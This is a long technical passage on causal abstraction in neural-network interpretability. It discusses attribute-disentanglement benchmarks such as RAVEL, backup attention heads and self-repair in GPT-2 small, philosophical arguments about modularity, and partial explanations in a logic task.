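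The two groups largely agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, with an accuracy of 70%, compared with 4% in the feed-forward layer. The name position is spread across attention heads as well as neurons. In their tests, each head in layer 8 scored 0% alone, and the two heads that earlier research had singled out scored less than 20% together.

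Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions would reject $h_3$, even though this unit carries the input in the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching with the full direction raises it to 5. But they don't rescale the remainder to length 1, which patching along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state that rescaling would make the loss larger. The correction doesn't help Makelov and colleagues, because their illusory direction then passes too. Only one direction in this network affects the output, and both remainders lie along it, so the test cannot distinguish $h_3$ from the illusory direction.

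A better argument in the reply is that the network copies its input in two ways. Write $s = h_1 + h_2$ and $d = h_1 - h_2$. Then

$$o = s - d + h_3,$$

and in ordinary runs all three terms equal $x$, so the network computes $x - x + x$. Patching $s$ replaces one of the positive terms and patching $h_3$ replaces the other. Nothing in the equation makes $h_3$ the true carrier of the input. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the copying network, where a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the two roles. They argue that real models are different, because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

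Either way, a high-level model with a single variable for "the network's copy of $x$" is unreliable. With a base of 1, setting $s$ to 5 gives an output of 5, and so does setting $h_3$ to 5. Setting both gives $5 - 1 + 5 = 9$. A model that keeps $s$, $d$ and $h_3$ as separate variables predicts all three results correctly, but it has as many variables as the hidden layer has neurons.

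## Changing one fact about a city in a language model

A language model can answer many questions about Paris, such as which country and continent it is in and which language people speak there. Each of these attributes is a candidate high-level variable. If country and language are separate variables with no arrow between them, changing the country should not change the language. If it does, either the intervention or the high-level model is wrong, but the side effect alone does not show which.

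### Paris with Tokyo's country

Suppose an experimenter has found a feature that seems to hold a city's country. They run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the feature into runs about Paris, and ask about the country, the language and the continent. Four high-level models make these predictions:

| High-level model | Country | Language | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attributes, no arrows between them | Japan | French | Europe |
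| Country affects continent | Japan | French | Asia |
| Country affects language and continent | Japan | Japanese | Asia |
| One variable holds all three | Japan | Japanese | Asia |

In the model without arrows, the language depends only on which city the text names, so for Paris the language equation gives French whatever the country is set to. If the network answers "Japanese", that equation has failed, which violates Woodward's second condition. In a model where country affects language, the same answer is not a violation, because the language equation still holds and only its input has changed. If one variable holds all three attributes, it is impossible to set the country alone.

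The last two rows are identical, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two cases. An experimenter whose feature accidentally includes the language and continent would get these answers even if the model without arrows were correct.

That model predicts that Japan is in Europe, which is geographically wrong. But the variables are the network's stored answers, and logic allows a network to store "Japan" alongside "Europe", whereas it does limit which values the two pixel counts can take together.

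### The RAVEL benchmark

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for experiments of this kind, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It lists the country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone of 3,552 cities, and has 150 prompt templates about cities, such as "Paris is in the continent of". A city's country determines its continent but not the reverse, while its time zone is only a good clue to its country. Latitude and longitude are less closely related, though both are numbers.

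Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, an open language model with 32 layers, on 800 cities and 90 templates on which its accuracy averaged 97.1%. They intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the city's name, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and copied each feature from a source city to a base city. The source text may ask about any attribute or be a Wikipedia sentence that only mentions the city.

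Two scores measure the result. For a feature meant to carry attribute $A$, one of $n$ attributes,

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr[\text{answer about } A = A_{\text{source}}],$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr[\text{answer about } B = B_{\text{base}}].$$

The cause score is the share of interventions that change the target as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The disentanglement score is their average. An intervention with no effect would score close to 50%, because its cause score would be close to 0% and its isolation score would be 100%.

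The table gives the disentanglement score averaged over the five entity types. "New cities" means entities, and "new wordings" means prompt templates, that were absent from training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

| What the experimenter copies | New cities (%) | New wordings (%) |
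|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features that predict it | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions that a linear classifier uses | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| A learned set of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, with multi-task training | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| The same, with multi-task training | 60.1 | 65.6 |

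For new cities, only the four methods trained on the results of interventions beat an intervention that does nothing. Intervening on the sparse autoencoder's feature for a city's language did almost nothing, leaving the other attributes alone 91.8% of the time and changing the language 5% of the time. Being able to read an attribute from the activations also didn't guarantee being able to change it. At layer 7, a linear classifier could identify the continent of an unseen city with 96% accuracy. But when Huang and colleagues copied the directions that such a classifier used at layer 16, the model's answer about the continent changed as intended only 21% of the time.

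Multi-task training adds examples in which the question is about another attribute and the answer should stay the same. Its effect is clearest in the separate scores for new cities:

| Target attribute | Ordinary search: target changed (%) | Ordinary search: others kept (%) | Multi-task search: target changed (%) | Multi-task search: others kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
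| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Side effects fell sharply for every attribute, but control over the target fell sharply too. With new wordings, the loss of control was worse for language, which the multi-task feature changed only 20% of the time.

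The isolation score averages over five other attributes, so it can also hide one bad pair. The multi-task country feature would still score 82.7% if four attributes never changed and the fifth stayed the same in only 13.5% of the interventions. Huang and colleagues' breakdown by pair shows that even the multi-task features for country and language changed each other's attribute, as did those for latitude and longitude.

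### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, made the country, continent and language of cities part of a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Their high-level model has a variable for each attribute and no arrows between them. Half of the test questions ask about the target and half about another attribute, so the share of correct predictions again combines control with isolation. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added a random baseline and a new method, which learns a feature from the network's own probabilities for a list of possible answers. These are the scores at the best layer of two open models:

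| What the experimenter copies | Gemma-2 2B: continent, country, language (%) | Llama-3.1 8B: continent, country, language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 62, 51, 55 | 62, 51, 57 |
| The whole vector | 62, 57, 56 | 62, 53, 57 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 72, 56, 59 | 72, 57, 57 |
| Selected neurons | 71, 65, 58 | 80, 59, 64 |
| Muratore and Mathis's directions | 80, 60, 64 | 77, 63, 67 |
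| Directions from distributed alignment search | 85, 67, 70 | 83, 64, 70 |

The random baseline is high because an intervention with no effect gets every question about the other attributes right. It also gets the target right whenever the two cities share a value. If 24% of the pairs shared a continent, for example, it would score 62%.

Mueller and colleagues take their results as evidence that the attributes can be separated, though weaker evidence in Llama. This is reasonable for the continent, where the best method beats random directions by more than 20 points, but doubtful for the country in Llama, where the margin is 13 points. A score of 64% could mean that the intervention never disturbed another attribute but changed the country only 28% of the time, or that it always changed the country but preserved the other attributes only 28% of the time. In Gemma, accuracy for the country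 was also generally lower when the source was a Wikipedia sentence instead of a question. Setting the country to Japan is therefore a somewhat ambiguous manipulation.

Sparse autoencoders still lag on this test. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, and *C²R* (2026) reports about the same disentanglement with and without a training constraint meant to stop features from splitting or absorbing one another. Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly and researchers treat the error differently. Mueller and colleagues add the error back after the intervention, while *SAEBench* (2025) leaves it out because including it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02.

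### Three readings of a side effect

Suppose the network now places Paris in Japan and gives its language as Japanese. The intervention may have been imprecise and copied the language along with the country. Ordinary distributed alignment search does not prevent this, because it is trained only to change the target. Imprecision explains many of the side effects in RAVEL well. For example, intervening on the ordinary continent feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time, and multi-task training removed most side effects of this kind.

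If a side effect persists after better training, the search may still have been too narrow. Huang and colleagues searched one token and one layer at a time for each attribute, and they note that an attribute may be spread over several tokens and layers. *HyperDAS* (2025) aims to automate the search over layers and tokens. It may also take a non-linear map to separate the attributes, as with the two values whose slots depended on a switch. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Muratore and Mathis still use only linear maps because they consider success with a non-linear map weaker evidence.

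The side effect may also be a real causal link. The network may work out a city's language from its country, in which case a precise intervention on the country should produce "Japanese". Time zone probably depends on continent in the same way, since time zone names often start with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". The isolation score counts all such changes as errors, and multi-task training steers the search away from any feature that causes them, so both assume the model without arrows instead of testing it.

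However, a single causal arrow cannot explain the pairs that were hardest to separate. Changing the country feature also changed the language, and changing the language feature also changed the country, but an arrow from country to language predicts only the first effect. A causal link between latitude and longitude is implausible in either direction, because knowing one helps little in working out the other.

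The remaining reading is that the network does not represent the two attributes separately, at least where the experimenter intervenes. If so, independent fixability fails, and a better-aimed intervention cannot restore it. In support of this reading, country and language stayed entangled under all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried, even though the methods had different training objectives and could separate language from continent. But all five selected either neurons or linear directions in the same vectors, so they may all miss the same kinds of representation.

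In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined a multi-task language feature in Llama-3.1 8B. On held-out examples, interventions gave the predicted answer only 14.3% of the time. Li and colleagues then linked two inputs whenever swapping the feature gave the predicted result in both directions, and looked for densely linked groups. They found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. Accuracy was about 98% within each group, but swaps between languages mostly failed. They conclude that the training isolated the language only by collapsing its representation.

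The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks because, when both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is still "English", so a feature with no effect would also pass. The failures between languages matter more. One would expect them if the network had no separate language variable at that place, but a poor search could also produce them.

For the multi-task country feature, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues infer that the network gradually separates the attributes. But isolation would also rise if the network computed a city's language from its country, because a change to the country at a later layer would come after the network had already partly computed the language.

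### Two experiments that would tell them apart

For most cities the language is the usual one for the country, so a randomly chosen source rarely shows whether the network copied the language or inferred it. Quebec City does, because it is in Canada but French-speaking. An experimenter could copy its country feature into a run about Tokyo and ask which language people speak there:

- "Japanese" means that changing the country had no side effect.
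- "English" points to a causal link, since the network has inferred the language from Canada.
- "French" means that Quebec City's own language came along with its country, either because the intervention was imprecise or because the network does not represent the two separately.

The experimenter would first need to check that the network answers "French" for Quebec City and associates Canada with English. Repeating the test on many such cities would show how often each answer occurs.

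The experimenter can separate the two explanations of "French" by setting the two attributes from different sources. Starting with Paris, they copy the country from Tokyo and the language from Cairo. If the network can hold the attributes separately and both features are precise, it will output "Japan" and "Arabic" regardless of the order of the changes. This holds even if country affects language, because setting the language directly overrides that effect. If one representation holds both attributes, the later change will overwrite or distort the earlier one.

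If this second test succeeded, it would show that the attributes can be fixed independently and that the earlier side effect came from an imprecise feature. Failure would be less conclusive, because two imprecise features can also interfere with each other. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with other layers, tokens and kinds of map before concluding that the network has no separate variables.

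Huang and colleagues ran neither test. They call the remaining side effects "ripple effects" and leave open whether one attribute causes the other. The scores from Mueller and colleagues and from Muratore and Mathis cannot replace these tests, because they measure only whether an answer matched the model without arrows, so wrong answers of "English" and "French" count the same.

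## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

When changing a city's country also changes its language, the high-level model may be missing an arrow. A missing arrow can also explain why removing an important part of a network sometimes barely changes its output. Other parts compensate, and they seem to follow a different equation after the removal than before it. If they really did, modularity would fail in the network itself.

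### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to a later one and adds it to the residual stream. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes sentences in which one name is repeated. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then John again, the model should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues later used the same task.

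They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is the score a language model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's score minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

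1. Several heads in the early layers detect that "John" has occurred twice and record where it first occurred.
2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both counted from zero. They copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a single name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to.

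Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The negative name movers now counted less against the right name, and head 10.7 began to count in its favor. Eight other heads also contributed after the removal, and the paper calls them backup name movers. Before the removal, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mostly to the wrong name.

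Not all eight can have reacted to the removal. The heads in one layer run in parallel, so they all read the residual stream before any of them adds to it. Removing a head can therefore affect only later layers:

| Backup heads | Removed heads they can respond to |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 9.7 | None |
| 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| 11.2, 11.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

Heads 9.0 and 9.7 produce exactly the same output with and without the name movers. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues chose heads by their effect after the removal, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary.

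### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to work when parts are missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that dropout is not necessary for backups to form. They studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model trained without dropout, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

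For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they may use.

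When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

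Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete and very uneven. On some tokens it more than made up for the missing head, so removing the head improved the prediction. They attributed some of the repair to small sets of neurons that normally erase what earlier heads have written, and possibly 30% of it to the normalisation that rescales the residual stream. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

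### A backup with a fixed equation

A network with two units shows why none of this requires an equation to change. Let $A$ be 1 on every ordinary input, and let

$$B = \max(0,\, 1 - A), \qquad O = A + B.$$

In an undisturbed run $B$ is 0, so a researcher who watches the network might propose the high-level equations $B = 0$ and $O = A + B$, with no arrow from $A$ to $B$. The table compares this model with one that includes the arrow:

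| Intervention | Actual $B$ | Actual output | Prediction without the arrow | Prediction with the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the high-level model without an arrow from $A$ to $B$, modularity fails because setting $A$ to 0 breaks the equation $B = 0$. The low-level equation for $B$ is the same in every row where $B$ runs freely, and only its input changes. Adding the arrow makes the high-level model modular again. McGrath and colleagues' toy model of self-repair has the same form. It contains a term that is zero while a unit has its normal value and makes up the loss otherwise. This term is a single fixed function with that unit among its inputs.

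The last row also provides a test for the arrow. If an experimenter removes $A$ and holds $B$ at its undisturbed value of 0, the output should collapse. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this test on the name-completion circuit. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs then lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response does cause part of the recovery. This drop is only about half of what the backups had gained, perhaps because other components made up for the frozen backups.

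Gong and colleagues also explain why researchers overlook such arrows. They prove that a fully dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in the usual measurements on the intact network, including the effect of removing it alone. In the toy network, setting $B$ to 0 changes nothing unless $A$ is also removed. They also cite *Rethinking circuit completeness in language models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that standard search methods can miss one of two redundant paths when either path alone can produce the behaviour.

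Their own method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It places a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the network is disturbed, as it should if particular arrows cause it.

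### A switch or a slope

Removing $A$ completely does not reveal the form of the arrow's equation. Suppose $B$ were a switch that is 1 when $A$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Setting $A$ to 0 would give the same result as the original equation. But at $A = 0.75$, the switch gives $B = 0$ and an output of 0.75, while the original equation gives $B = 0.25$ and an output of 1.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used partial changes of this kind. They paired each input with a partner that has the opposite answer, and moved a component's activation in steps from its value on the input towards its value on the partner. They call the position on this scale the dose, $\lambda$. It is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value. They then measured how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

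$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the later component helps more as the earlier one's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2 9B opposed the right answer in the undisturbed model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. They conclude that removal releases an existing response rather than switching on a new one.

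They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small by changing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together in 300 pairs of sentences. Ten heads they tested were in layers 10 and 11, where the change could reach them. Seven followed the line closely, all with negative slopes:

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 |
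| 11.6 | Not in the circuit | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 |

Ahmad and colleagues label 11.6 as a backup, but it is not among Wang and colleagues' eight. Two of the backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. Head 10.7 showed by far the strongest response. It normally suppresses the right name, so much of the apparent takeover is 10.7 suppressing that name less. Name mover 10.0 also acts as a weak backup for the two name movers in the layer before it.

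The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response at first. The response became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, because 11.10 had been responding to 10.7 as well. This is a small example of a missing arrow, since the equation for 11.10 looked irregular until it included 10.7 as a cause.

The evidence is better for a gradual response than for a straight line. In the four larger models, a slightly bent curve predicted the held-out doses more accurately than the line did. The responses also level off beyond the partner's value, so the line covers a limited range. The choice between a switch, a curve and a line affects how much a researcher has to write down, but it does not matter for modularity, because each is a fixed equation.

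The dose scale also shows that "remove this head" is ambiguous. Suppose an activation is 3 on the original input and 1 on the partner. Replacing it with 2 is a dose of 0, while replacing it with 0 is a dose of −2, which overshoots the partner's value. Setting activations to zero, to an average or to a value from a random text therefore disturbs the network by different amounts, which also vary from one input to the next. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced head 9.6 with its average, the average fell outside the range between the two partners' values in 40% of the pairs.

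This may explain some of the unevenness Rushing and Nanda found, since they used values from random texts. It is too early to say, as Ahmad and colleagues do, that self-repair has a single explanation, because they tested two narrow tasks with carefully matched inputs, and Rushing and Nanda's most irregular results came from ordinary text.

### Gene knockouts, toasters and sealed bombs

Philosophers of science have argued over similar cases in biology. Sandra Mitchell claimed in 2008 and 2009 that complex living systems often fail to be modular. Her evidence, as Boone reconstructs it, is that biologists can often disable a gene without visibly changing the organism. If the organism has reorganised itself to compensate for the loss, the intervention has changed causal relations far from the gene. Mitchell concludes that complex systems need new methods of causal inference, because the standard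 ones assume that interventions don't cause such changes.

Boone distinguishes redundancy from reorganisation. An engine is redundant if it has a spare carburettor that takes over when the main one fails, and its other causal relations can stay as they were. An engine that turned itself into a diesel engine when its spark plugs failed would be reorganising, and only reorganisation seems to conflict with modularity. Boone argues that apparent reorganisation often comes from feedback loops that drive a system towards a particular outcome. These loops make causal inference harder, but each relation in them can still be modular.

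Feedback cannot explain the backup heads. During a single run, information in GPT-2 small moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so nothing that head 11.2 does can affect head 9.9. Generating longer text does create a loop, because each new token becomes part of the next input, but these experiments stop at one token. A head in layer 10 can read the running total in the residual stream and correct it, which resembles feedback, but it can't change what layer 9 has already added.

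A footnote in Boone's paper fits the network better than his main argument does. Boone points out that if moving a mousetrap's hammer changed the strength of the spring through some unknown mechanism, the causal diagram would be wrong and would need an arrow from the hammer to the spring, but modularity would not have failed. Gene knockouts may sometimes call for the same correction, but biologists can't check by reading an organism's equations, as researchers can with a neural network.

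Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, argues more broadly that causal systems need not be modular and generally are not. Unlike Woodward, she calls a system modular, roughly, if each effect has its own cause that affects nothing else in the system. One of her counterexamples is a toaster whose lever is bolted to the rack. The lever's movement raises the toast and also breaks the electrical circuit, but nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone. Another is a bomb sealed so well that nobody can interfere with one step of its mechanism without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity in her sense, either such a bomb would be impossible or the steps inside it would not be causes and effects. She rightly finds both conclusions odd.

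She also denies that causal inference requires separate causes. Suppose an outside change raises $x$ by 2 units and the effect by 7 units. If the experimenter knows that 1 of those 7 units came by other routes, the other 6 came through $x$, so each unit of $x$ must add 3. A cause that acts only through $x$ is the special case in which the other routes add 0, and the experimenter has to know that too.

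A language model in ordinary use is not modular in Cartwright's sense, because the prompt is the only outside cause and it affects every head. Someone who can only send prompts is in much the same position as someone outside the sealed bomb. But researchers with access to the activations can overwrite an individual activation, which gives it a separate outside cause.

Woodward's second condition is closer to another sense of modularity that Cartwright describes and sets aside, in which one law is replaced by one that fixes its effect at a chosen value, while all the other laws stay the same. She sees no reason to assume that such replacements are always possible. They are always possible for a network's activations, but her doubt still applies to high-level variables, as the pixel counts showed.

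### How many arrows before the model stops simplifying?

Adding enough variables and arrows to a high-level model of a feedforward network can always restore modularity. Every activation is a fixed function of earlier ones, so the additions eventually reproduce the low-level model, which is modular. No experiment could therefore refute the missing-arrow answer, and it is useful only if a few arrows are enough.

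The order of the layers limits how many arrows the diagram can have. If each head has one variable at the end of the sentence, an arrow can run only from an earlier layer to a later one. This allows at most 14 arrows from the three name movers to the eight backups, instead of 24. The 13 heads in the last stage of the circuit (the name movers, the backups and the negative name movers) can have at most 54 arrows among them. All 144 heads in the model can have 9,504, and a diagram with that many arrows would be little more than a description of how the network is built.

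Far fewer arrows seem to matter for this task. If 9.6 and 9.9 count as one variable, Ahmad and colleagues' results imply nine arrows: one from that variable to each of the seven heads in the table, one from it to 11.10, and one from 10.7 to 11.10. Most have a simple equation, and a person can still work with such a model. But the number depends on what counts as a negligible effect. When they analysed the data with a different reference run, all ten heads had slopes distinguishable from zero.

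A modeller could merge heads to reduce the number of arrows, but would need separate variables for the name movers in layers 9 and 10. A single variable for the name movers' total output, with one arrow to a variable for the backups' total output, would be ambiguous, because the effect of changing it depends on which head changes. Reducing the name movers' total through 9.9 can affect six of the backups, while reducing it by the same amount through 10.0 can affect only the two in layer 11. The model would need an arrow from the layer 9 variable to the layer 10 variable, because 10.0 also responds to the other two name movers.

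A model that merged all 13 heads into one variable, the total push towards the right name, would need no arrows at this stage. In the toy network, the corresponding variable is $A + B$, which determines the output exactly. But setting $A$ to 0 leaves this sum at 1, and nothing in the model explains why. Removing a single head would have no high-level counterpart, just like fixing one vote in a group of 33. This model is modular and simple because it does not describe the experiment that revealed the backups.

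Completeness tests show how much the larger models still leave out. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole network, then compared the remaining logit differences. These were close for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Their circuit already included the known backup heads, so a simpler account without those heads is missing other things as well.

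Gong and colleagues measured only how well a circuit reproduces the network's response when the three name movers are missing. Without backups, the circuit's response differed from the network's by 0.47. Adding the eight documented backups and the rest of the published circuit reduced the gap to 0.30, and adding the eight heads that their own method ranked highest reduced it to 0.24. Another set of eight heads reduced it to 0.18, but removing those heads affected the output quite differently from removing the known backups. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones.

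A causal model can also need more numbers to describe its arrows when their effects interact. If a backup head's response to three name movers is the sum of three separate responses, its equation needs one number for each arrow and one for the baseline. If the responses interact, it may need a separate number for each of the eight combinations of present and missing heads. With ten earlier heads, the equation needs 11 numbers if the responses are additive and as many as 1,024 if they interact.

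There is evidence of such interactions. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Their method measures the growth in a backup's effect, which they prove is the sum of all its interactions with the missing heads. With three missing heads, there are seven such terms: three with one missing head, three with two and one with all three. The method finds backups quickly because it needs only the sum, but the sum does not provide the backup's equation. Ahmad and colleagues also found interactions in models where two neurons carried most of the signal. Weakening both neurons slightly had more effect on later components than the two separate changes added together.

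The variety of inputs may be a bigger obstacle than the number of heads. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, and a model with about ten arrows is still a large simplification for those sentences. Gong and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with how much each head actually contributed to the repair in 12 cases from four mechanisms. The two agreed better than chance in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda studied, the neurons responsible for the repair differ from prompt to prompt. A high-level model of that text would need more variables to determine which arrows matter on a given prompt, and nobody has yet shown that a small number of them would be enough.

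## A logic task in which the explanation holds for only some inputs

A high-level model can hold on some inputs and fail on others because it leaves out a variable that separates them. Li and colleagues, who grouped cities by whether a language feature could be swapped between them, also use their method to find such missing variables. Their clearest example is a logic task for GPT-2 small. The network reads six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and judges whether a formula about them is true:

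$$o_1 = (t_2 \neq t_4), \quad o_2 = (t_0 \neq t_5), \quad o_3 = (t_1 = t_3),$$

$$o_4 = o_1 \land o_2, \qquad o_5 = o_4 \lor o_3,$$

where $\land$ (AND) gives True only if both of its inputs are True. After training, the network was right on 99.7% of test inputs. It had learned only from inputs and answers, so it might instead compute $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$, which always has the same value.

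### What the failed swaps have in common

Li and colleagues begin with a deliberately crude high-level model whose only variable is the answer, $o_5$, and use distributed alignment search to find single directions that carry it. One direction at the final output position has almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Another, at token position 77 in layer 7, scores about 0.78, which is well above chance but too low for a reliable explanation.

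To see where the second direction fails, they link two inputs when swaps between them succeed, as they did with the cities, and search for groups with at least 98% of the possible links. The inputs split into two groups according to whether $o_4$ is True or False.

A direction that carried only $o_3$ would produce this split. Copying it from a source to a base would give $o_4(\text{base}) \lor o_3(\text{source})$, while the crude model predicts $o_4(\text{source}) \lor o_3(\text{source})$. In the data, $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each True half the time. If they are independent, $o_4$ is True for a quarter of the inputs, and the swaps should turn out as follows:

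| $o_4$ in the base | $o_4$ in the source | Share of swaps | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | All |
| True | True | 1/16 | All |
| False | True | 3/16 | Half |
| True | False | 3/16 | Half |

The expected accuracy is 13/16, or 0.81, which is close to the measured 0.78.

In the crude model, the output equals the value stored at position 77. This equation holds when $o_4$ is False, but when $o_4$ is True, the output is True regardless of the stored value. The crude model omits $o_4$ as a cause. A model with separate variables for $o_3$ and $o_4$ works for both groups of inputs.

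Only inputs where $o_4$ is False can show whether the direction controls the answer. When $o_4$ is True, the answer is always True, so a direction with no effect would also pass the test, as it would among the English-speaking cities.

Li and colleagues repeat the procedure for $o_4$. They find it almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, and less accurately at position 78 in layer 5. When they group the inputs by swaps at position 78 in layer 5, $o_1$ is always False in one group. This is consistent with the direction there carrying only $o_1$, because $o_4$ must be False whenever $o_1$ is. A direct search for each variable supports both results, since it finds $o_3$ at position 77 and $o_1$ at position 78. They conclude that the network computes $o_4$ and then combines it with $o_3$, rather than using the equivalent formula.

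The method does not always reveal a missing variable. In another experiment, the prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", and Gemma-2 2B answered a question about one of them. In the high-level model, the network uses a statement's position to find the answer. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. This explanation held mainly for the first three statements and the last one, and failed for the six between them. Li and colleagues don't propose a variable that would explain those six.

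A high score inside a group comes partly from the search, which looks for inputs that pass. Li and colleagues therefore train a classifier to assign new inputs to groups. For the ten statements, accuracy within the group where the explanation should hold was 90% with a rule based on position alone and 98% with a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features.

### Worst-case and average error

Scores like these treat abstraction as a matter of degree. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure the degree by the worst case. Let $L(u, i)$ be the low-level state that results from outside setting $u$ and intervention $i$, and let $H$ do the same for the high-level model. With a distance $d$ between high-level states, the error is

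$$d_\tau(L, H) = \min_{\tau_U} \max_{i,\,u}\; d\Big(\tau\big(L(u, i)\big),\; H\big(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\big)\Big).$$

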